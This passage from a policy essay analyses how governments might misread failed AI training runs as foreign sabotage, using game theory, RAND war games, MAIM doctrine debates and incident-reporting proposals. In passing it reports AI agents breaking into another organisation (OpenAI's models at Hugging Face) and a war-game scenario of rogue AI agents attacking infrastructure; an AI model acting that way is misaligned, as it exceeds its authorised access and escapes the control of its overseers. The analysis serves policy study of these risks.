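Rarer mistakes delay the decline but don't change this long-run average. If each player misreads 1% of the other's moves, it will still have about a 68% chance of holding back in round 50, and that chance will keep falling towards 50%.

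The result changes a great deal if one kind of mistake is more common. Let a be the chance of reading peace as an attack, and m the chance of reading an attack as peace. False alarms start retaliation and missed attacks stop it. In the long run these balance, so a player holds back in a share h of the rounds, where

h = m / (a + m)

and each player's average score is 1 + 3h − h².

| False-alarm rate (a) | Missed-attack rate (m) | Rounds in which a player holds back | Average score |
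|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 33% | 1.89 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 2.90 |

Players whose only error is mistaking peace for an attack end up in permanent conflict, scoring 1 point a round. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this takes 150 rounds on average, and the retaliation never stops because neither player ever overlooks an attack. A laboratory that learned to catch more attacks without reducing its false alarms would move up the table, towards more conflict. But the game understates the harm of missed attacks, because a tit-for-tat player never attacks first on purpose. A rival that did would benefit from every attack its victim overlooked.

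### How much to forgive

The usual remedy is to leave some apparent attacks unpunished. The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that, with these scores, a player should forgive about one apparent attack in three.

The reason for that number is fairly simple. A state that launches a single surprise attack scores 5 instead of 3, so it gains 2. In the next round it returns to peace, and if the victim retaliates, it scores 0 instead of 3. If the victim forgives a fraction f of attacks, the expected cost of the retaliation is 3(1 − f). The attack is not worth making as long as

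3(1 − f) ≥ 2

which means that f can be at most one third. A player that forgives more often invites attacks, and one that forgives less often takes longer to recover from mistakes. With one third, two players who misread 1% of each other's moves average 2.98. They do equally well if all their mistakes are false alarms, the case that ends in permanent conflict without forgiveness.

In 1995 Jianzhong Wu and the political scientist Robert Axelrod used computer tournaments to test ways of coping with random errors. Generosity worked well, and so did contrition, in which a player that has attacked by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without hitting back. But a player can be contrite only if it knows it made a mistake. A government that mistakes a broken chip for an attack thinks its retaliation was justified, so generosity is more useful against this kind of error.

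Covert sabotage leaves less room for generosity. The calculation above assumes that the victim notices every attack. If it notices only a fraction d, the condition becomes

3 × d × (1 − f) ≥ 2

If a victim misses a third of all attacks, d is two thirds and f has to be zero, because the missed attacks already let the attacker go unpunished as often as deterrence allows. If the victim misses more than that, a rival gains from a surprise attack even when the victim retaliates every time it notices one. A government that overestimated its ability to detect attacks and also forgave a third of those it found would be easy to exploit.

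### What the game leaves out

Nobody knows how long a "round" would be, so 150 rounds could take decades or weeks. If a government looked for sabotage only in finished training runs, and there were four a year, 150 rounds would take about 37 years. If it judged every interruption of a run like Llama 3's, which averaged 7.8 a day, they would take less than three weeks. Officials who considered sabotage only after rare and serious failures would therefore have far fewer chances to make a wrong diagnosis.

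The game also assumes that each mistake is independent. A real government that thinks it was attacked last month will be more suspicious of the next fault, so its false-alarm rate rises when it most needs to fall. The game has only two players, so it leaves out the risk of blaming the wrong state, which is the central problem in the model by Baliga and colleagues. Every act of sabotage in the game is equally severe, whereas a real government could respond to a suspected attack with a protest or a small countermeasure and lose less if it was wrong.

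The game's largest omission may be that it has no end. Tit for tat works because an attacker has to face its victim again. A state that expected to win the race outright would have little reason to fear punishment afterwards. Root extends the basic game with repeated rounds, AI-based "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first, and finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that grow over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intend.

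Martin and Kelly (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. The results of such games depend heavily on the scores one assigns to winning, losing and disaster, which nobody can measure. The game with errors is better evidence for the narrower claim that false alarms can lead two governments to fight even when neither wants to.

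### How states have responded to cyberattacks

Iran's response to Stuxnet is the nearest real example. Iran didn't retaliate while the worm was damaging its centrifuges, apparently because it hadn't recognised the attack. Its likely response began in late 2011, when attackers started repeatedly overloading the websites of large American banks, and continued in August 2012, when malware erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco. American officials blamed Iran for both. According to a 2013 NSA briefing paper leaked by Edward Snowden, intelligence indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme. The paper also noted that Iran's own oil industry had suffered a similar attack a few months before Aramco did.

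These attacks were expensive, but they killed nobody and didn't start a war, which supports the view that states can absorb sabotage. But Iran responded to the 2021 power failure at Natanz partly by speeding up the nuclear programme that the sabotage was meant to slow. Israel and Iran went to war in 2025 over the programme as a whole, and it is hard to say how much the years of sabotage contributed.

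Experiments also suggest that people respond to cyberattacks with some restraint. In a survey experiment that the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published in 2019, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack, even when they thought the two were of similar size. Schneider also reviewed war games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, and found that players seldom responded to cyberattacks with force. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano used simulations and surveys, and found that people often chose cyber operations as a substitute for military action, which helped keep a crisis from growing.

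This evidence is fairly consistent and suggests that a sudden jump from one false alarm to open war is unlikely. But members of the public don't decide how a state retaliates, and players in a war game don't put a real country at risk. None of the experiments put people in the position of the Chinese leaders in the scenario, who face a failure that might be an accident in a project they think their country's future depends on.

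### What players did in RAND's exercise

A RAND exercise came closer to that position, although the attack in it was obvious. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game called "Robot Insurgency". The players, acting as senior members of the US National Security Council, learned that a cyberattack had taken over self-driving cars, drones, robots and utilities, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

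In the first half, players in all four runs discussed who the likely attacker was, and their recommendations depended heavily on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would immediately need China's help to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

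The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since they could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first half would therefore have done harm beyond the retaliation itself, by making an enemy of the country whose help they needed. Players also said that if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they would lean towards a more aggressive response. A laboratory that can't explain why its last training run failed would face similar uncertainty before the next one.

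Smith and colleagues' list of capabilities that players wanted included a way to determine whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional. Some months later, a real incident raised much the same question, when OpenAI's models intruded at Hugging Face.

The exercise is a better guide to what officials would argue about than to what they would do. The players had no classified information, had not prepared and did not have to convince a president. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and current or former officials made up a majority in only one of the four runs. No comparison group learned the attacker's identity from the start, so the exercise doesn't show how much the uncertainty changed the players' decisions.

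### Whether an AI race would be different

One could argue from the evidence on cyberattacks that a false alarm over a training run would do little harm. States have tolerated a great deal of hacking without going to war, so the supposed victim might complain, or sabotage something in return, and the matter would probably end there.

The main reason to doubt this is that earlier victims seldom thought they were about to lose everything. Jervis argues that states start wars more often because they fear the consequences of not fighting than because victory looks attractive. Austria and Germany went to war in 1914 largely because they thought time was against them. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army saw only about an even chance of victory and its navy expected to lose half its ships. A government that thought its rival was about to gain permanent superiority through AI might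 accept similar odds.

A failed training run can set a developer back by months, so its government may feel further behind just as it starts to suspect sabotage. Jervis thinks states are especially likely to strike when they believe they can win now, see little hope of a settlement and expect their military position to get worse. A false alarm would tend to reduce hopes of a settlement, and the failed run would make the government's future position look worse.

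Other simulations give some support to this argument. RAND ran a second exercise, "Two Moonshots", about the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response and were willing to bypass the government's normal procedures, which would leave less time to check a diagnosis. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that believed they were falling behind sometimes took military action to stop the leader. But a game about a race to AGI starts from the premise that there is a race, so these results are better evidence of how people act on that belief than of how many real leaders hold it.

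The belief could be wrong. In the CNAS report, Stokes argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the others, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power and might sometimes fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country ever faces a single moment of defeat. Mazarr adds that neither government currently seems to expect such a moment. American officials think they are ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model.

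Governments act on what they expect. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, whether or not the advantage would last. Similarly, leaders who wrongly believed they had lost the race because of one failed training run would be just as frightened as leaders who were right.

Experts also disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, thinks speed itself is dangerous because hurried competitors neglect safety and security. Brundage's concern seems more pressing for diagnosis, because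 engineers who cut corners are likely to cause more failures and keep poorer records of them. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which rivals would find difficult during a race.

### The hair-trigger argument

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND applied these worries to MAIM itself in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response to the original proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that came out soon after it. They argued, as Mazarr later summarised, that it would be difficult to know when a rival's AI had become dangerous enough to attack, because there is no obvious threshold and intelligence about the rival's progress would be unreliable. Each side would therefore watch the other with something close to paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They warned that the result might be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

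Mazarr contrasts this with the Cold War, when both superpowers could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. A government that received a doubtful warning of an attack could wait without losing its ability to respond. Under MAIM, a rival may finish its superintelligence during the wait and then be able to prevent any attack, so leaders would have a reason to act before they were sure.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even without a written theory of deterrence, states would fear a rival's superintelligence and have spies and hackers preparing to interfere with it. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would still push them towards early or mistaken attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to bring order to this situation through agreed escalation ladders, talks about what each side would not tolerate, and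 eventually inspections.

Their reply is convincing about fear of a rival's progress. The misread chip stockpile in Arnold's example could occur without any doctrine of sabotage, as long as two governments are suspicious of each other and both think the technology could be decisive. MAIM as they describe it also includes measures against misunderstanding, which the hair-trigger argument largely ignores.

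It is less convincing about failed training runs. An announced threat of sabotage makes ordinary faults look suspicious, so a disappointing model that engineers would otherwise have blamed on a bug becomes a matter for the country's leaders. How much suspicion the announcement adds depends on whether the states were already secretly sabotaging each other. If they were, the victims had good reason to be suspicious, and the announcement would help them realise it. Otherwise, it would make it easier to blame a rival for failures that their own hardware and software had caused.

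## What states can do to make errors rarer and less costly

Engineers may need weeks to explain a failed training run, and their government may have to decide sooner whether to blame a rival. Before deciding, the government can ask the rival about the failure or let a neutral party examine the evidence. States have tried both measures to manage the risks of nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. They mostly prevent false alarms and accusations against the wrong state. They do much less about missed attacks, because a government that doesn't suspect sabotage has no reason to use them.

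### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. On 30 September 1971 they signed an agreement that requires each to notify the other immediately if an accidental or unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and so create a risk of war. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk.

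The clause about interference addresses a problem similar to that of a failed training run. A radar that goes blank may have broken down, or an enemy may have blinded it before an attack. The agreement also lets either side ask for information about an unexplained incident. A similar rule for AI would make such requests routine, so a government could ask about a ruined run without seeming to accuse anyone.

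But governments would have more reason to keep quiet about AI. A developer that reports a ruined training run reveals that it has fallen behind and, if the run was sabotaged, confirms to the saboteur that the attack worked.

The agreement also played no part in catching the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. In November 1979 test data got into the live computers of the American missile-warning centre, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes by checking the radars and satellites directly. Communication between the two governments mattered only afterwards. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter about the alarm several days later, after the press had reported it.

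### Hotlines for cyber incidents

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended this approach to computer networks. Their governments' technical emergency teams would exchange information about malware. Officials could ask about serious incidents through centres the two countries had created under a 1987 agreement to reduce nuclear risks. In a crisis, a secure telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

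A hotline can prevent a false alarm only if the victim uses it before making a public accusation and the other side answers. The United States used the nuclear centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the presidential election. It was no longer asking whether Russia was responsible, because it had publicly accused Russia more than three weeks earlier, and Russia continued to deny involvement. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

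The exchange between technical teams may be the most useful part for AI. An innocent government's denial proves little, but its engineers may have seen the same fault. If a Chinese laboratory had already found the summation bug that crashed GPT-4.5's training, it could have told OpenAI where to look. OpenAI could have tested the advice without trusting the laboratory, by correcting the function and seeing whether the crashes stopped. This works best when both countries use the same chips and software, which American export controls make less likely. A company may also hesitate to help a competitor.

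### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which agree on the main points. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

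It is unclear whether a ruined training run would count as an incident. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, discussed AI safety with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng before the visit. Bessent told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that the talks covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors, such as terrorists, who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Bessent did not mention sabotage by either government. A week after the two governments announced the channel, he said he still planned to propose a notification process, so they had probably settled few of the details.

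By mid-November Bessent was saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such warnings could prevent one kind of false alarm. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing concluded that the US government was responsible. But a victim that can't explain its own failure needs to ask the other side about it, and nothing public shows that the channel is meant for questions.

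The dialogue's stated purpose is broad enough to allow questions about unexplained AI failures. Bessent said on 10 November that it should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Its value will depend largely on how the two governments use it. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who talk every month can ask about a strange failure without causing alarm, whereas a first call in the middle of a crisis may sound like a threat.

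Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement. If both governments kept to it, no automated system could launch a military strike over suspected sabotage before a person had questioned the diagnosis. However, a covert cyberattack might not count as a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) also notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

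On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the AI dialogue as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that the session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The UN norm on blaming states

After asking its questions, a government still has to decide whom to blame. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the damage. The group also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations. The General Assembly then called on all members to follow the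 group's report. In 2021 a second group added that states should consider the results of consultations with the other states concerned.

The norm mainly protects against wrong attribution, but it can also prevent false alarms. All relevant information about a failed training run would include how often such runs fail by accident, which an intelligence agency might otherwise overlook.

Its weakness is that a state only has to "consider" the information. Nobody judges whether it considered enough, and it has no duty to publish its evidence or wait a set time. The wider context can also add to suspicion. If a rival has threatened to sabotage AI projects, officials can cite the threat as relevant information and accuse the rival on weak technical evidence.

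Governments could make the norm more useful by turning it into a procedure for their own analysts. Before blaming a foreign state in a report, analysts could be required to list the innocent explanations, say how they tested each one, and contact anyone named in the evidence. In the Illinois water pump case, one phone call to Jim Mimlitz would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

### Investigators from outside

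Even a careful government may fail to convince others, because the victim is judging its own case. As a remedy, RAND's 2017 report *Stateless Attribution* recommended an international consortium of technical and policy experts from universities, research organisations and companies, with no formal role for governments. The consortium would investigate major cyber incidents when victims asked it to and publish its findings so other experts could check them.

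RAND designed the consortium to name attackers, but the same experts could first work out whether there had been an attack. They would have less reason than the company to blame a foreign power, and less reason than a security agency to confirm a threat. Publishing their findings would let specialists catch mistakes early. Otherwise a mistake can last for decades, as it did when the verdict of the 1898 *Maine* inquiry stood for 78 years before a new study overturned it.

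The consortium would have no spies or intercepted messages, which were decisive in tracing the Moonlight Maze intrusions to Russia, so it could do more to show that a failure was accidental than to prove which government was responsible for sabotage. It would also need the victim's consent, and its members' governments could still put pressure on them. Nobody appears to have created a consortium on the scale RAND proposed.

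States could instead investigate together, as they do after plane crashes. International aviation rules give the country where an aircraft was built and the country of its airline the right to take part in the inquiry. But investigators with access to the same evidence can still disagree. In October 1999, an EgyptAir flight from New York crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. American and Egyptian investigators had the same flight recordings. The Americans concluded that the relief co-pilot's actions caused the crash, without determining his motive, while the Egyptians blamed a mechanical fault in the tail. Each country's conclusion spared its own industry, since the airline was Egyptian and the aircraft was a Boeing.

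### Why a laboratory may refuse, and a rival may not believe it

An outside investigator would need the laboratory's logs, code and checkpoints, which contain some of its most valuable secrets. These include how many chips a project uses, how its software divides the work and how quickly the model is improving. A competitor who obtained a checkpoint could run the model. Records of past failures also show which faults the engineers notice quickly and which they miss. If an investigator came from the suspected state, those records might help that state plan a later attack.

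A company also has its lawyers, insurers and investors to think about, and its government may not want to reveal how it learned of an intruder. They could all prefer an unconvincing accusation to a convincing one that reveals their secrets.

If the laboratory opens its records, the rival could still suspect that somebody edited the logs or left out the embarrassing parts, because the laboratory controls the machines that wrote them. To be believed, the laboratory would have to prepare before anything went wrong. During the run, it could regularly send hashes of its logs, code, data and checkpoints to a neutral organisation. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the files, but after a failure, investigators could use them to confirm that the records they received were the ones that existed at the time. They could then repeat selected training steps in a closed facility and publish only the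 result.

This would make it hard for a laboratory to invent a story afterwards, but it could still prepare one in advance by recording false logs from the beginning, or by leaving a bug in place to blame on an intruder. The method also favours findings of ordinary failure over sabotage, because investigators can publish a bug without exposing the whole model, whereas proof of sabotage may require details of the break-in that the victim wants to keep secret.

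A company might more readily open its records to its own government. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident. The agency could then examine the AI system and its documentation to find the cause. Ortega models this on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The proposal would not normally cover a ruined training run, because it applies to systems already released and defines an incident as an event that weakens the company's case that the system poses no threat to national security.

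If a government extended such a scheme to training, its own engineers could check a company's claim of foreign sabotage before diplomats repeated it. The scheme would need a high threshold, since a run like Llama 3's would otherwise produce about eight reports a day. A 24-hour deadline is too short for a diagnosis, since ByteDance's engineers spent several days testing the machines involved in a single hang. The first report should state what happened, confirm that the company has saved the evidence, and leave the cause blank, because officials may treat the company's first guess as a finding.

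### Three doctrines

States would take all these measures under a wider policy towards the rival's AI projects, and that policy affects how suspicious each government is to begin with. The three main proposals would affect the two errors differently.

| Doctrine | Main measures | Effect on false alarms | Effect on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Threat of sabotage, agreed escalation ladders, inspections | More suspicion from the threat, partly offset by talks and inspections | Victims look harder for sabotage |
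| Resilient Equilibrium (Mazarr) | Mutual pledge not to attack AI projects, better intelligence, resilience | Fewer, if both sides believe the pledge | More, if one side secretly breaks it |
| AGI Rideout (Frelinger and Mueller) | More resilient AI projects, and defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces | More time to correct them | Less damage from some attacks |

With an agreed escalation ladder under MAIM, both governments would know how serious each act of sabotage was, which could limit the response once a victim had recognised an attack. The ladder would not help engineers decide whether a broken chip had been sabotaged. Inspections are more promising. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want them chiefly to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial services, so inspections would mainly prevent sabotage by a state that had misread its rival's activities, as in Arnold's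 example of the chip stockpile. But inspectors can also attract suspicion, as the IAEA's did after the 2012 explosion at Fordow. An American inspector who had visited a Chinese data centre a week before its training run failed could expect to be suspected too.

### A pledge not to attack

Mazarr would replace the threat with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, which Washington would make its official doctrine. Mazarr doesn't expect the promise to remove all concern, because the two countries trust each other too little, but sees it as a base for further measures. The countries could start by working together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

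If each side believed the pledge, it would assume a lower base rate of sabotage, so the same suspicious finding would cause less alarm. This helps only if attacks become rarer. If one government secretly broke the pledge, the other's trust would make the attack easier to miss.

The pledge itself has an encouraging precedent. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites covered, despite repeated armed conflict. But covert sabotage of a training run, unlike an air raid on a reactor, might not be obvious.

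A closer comparison is the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi that their governments would not steal trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had started before the agreement, and in 2018 a senior NSA official said China was violating it. So experts had trouble measuring compliance even for thefts that left traces. In the basic game in Root's paper, each side also does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. A pledge changes this incentive only if a government expects to be caught or values the agreement for other reasons.

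Mazarr's plan also calls for the greatest possible knowledge of AI programmes in China and the ability to attribute attacks. Better intelligence could expose a broken pledge, but if Chinese engineers found American spying software after a failed run, they might reasonably doubt the pledge. Washington could reduce this risk by relying more on satellites, human sources and voluntary disclosure, and less on access to the training clusters.

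### Surviving an attack long enough to investigate it

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They present this as a way to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible however AI develops, rather than as a way to win the AI race or slow it down.

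Time to investigate would be a valuable by-product. Suppose officials think a rival sabotaged a run with probability p. Let H be the harm from punishing the rival if it is innocent, and W the cost of waiting for the engineers, including any further attacks in the meantime. If the investigation will find the truth and later retaliation would work as well as immediate retaliation, waiting is better when

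W < (1 − p) × H

At a probability of 70%, officials should wait if the harm from waiting is less than 30% of H. If a state has one vulnerable data centre and poorly protected checkpoints, a second attack might do so much damage that the harm from waiting is half of H, so officials would retaliate at once. If spare machines and secure backups cut that harm to a tenth of H, the same evidence would lead them to investigate first.

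A government that thinks second place means defeat will still fear that its rival will win the race in the meantime, however many spare data centres it has. The other half of the strategy addresses that fear. A government that expects to be able to defend itself even if its rival builds AGI first has less to lose from a few weeks' delay.

Extra capacity helps after an attack that cuts power or causes a series of crashes, but it does little against one that slowly corrupts the model, because engineers may copy the damaged weights to every backup site before they notice anything wrong.

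### Whether protection looks like a bid for dominance

MAIM's supporters have a serious objection to hardening, because their scheme restrains each government by leaving its AI project open to sabotage. If China moved its largest training cluster under a mountain, American officials could conclude that it was preparing to build a superintelligence that nobody could stop, and they might attack before the site was finished. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defence, which they strictly limited in a 1972 treaty, partly because a country that could shield itself from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

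Mazarr instead concludes from the Cold War that protecting each side's ability to retaliate made both countries safer. On this view, MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence because it makes the first strike part of the system.

The right comparison depends on what the protected project can do. If advanced AI arrives gradually and gives no one a decisive advantage, as Mazarr expects, a hardened data centre is little threat to anyone. If the first superintelligence could disarm every rival, protecting the project would take away their last chance to intervene. Neither government can be sure which is true, and each may assume the worst case when the other hardens its data centres.

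Some protections should alarm rivals less than others. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure, which would leave a rival with worse intelligence and make it more suspicious. Secure logs, repeatable training runs and protected checkpoints hide nothing new about a project's size or purpose, and they help engineers tell a fault from an attack. But they also make sabotage less effective, so a strict supporter of MAIM might still object. A government could explain these measures in advance and let inspectors confirm them, but that would show a possible attacker how its defences work.
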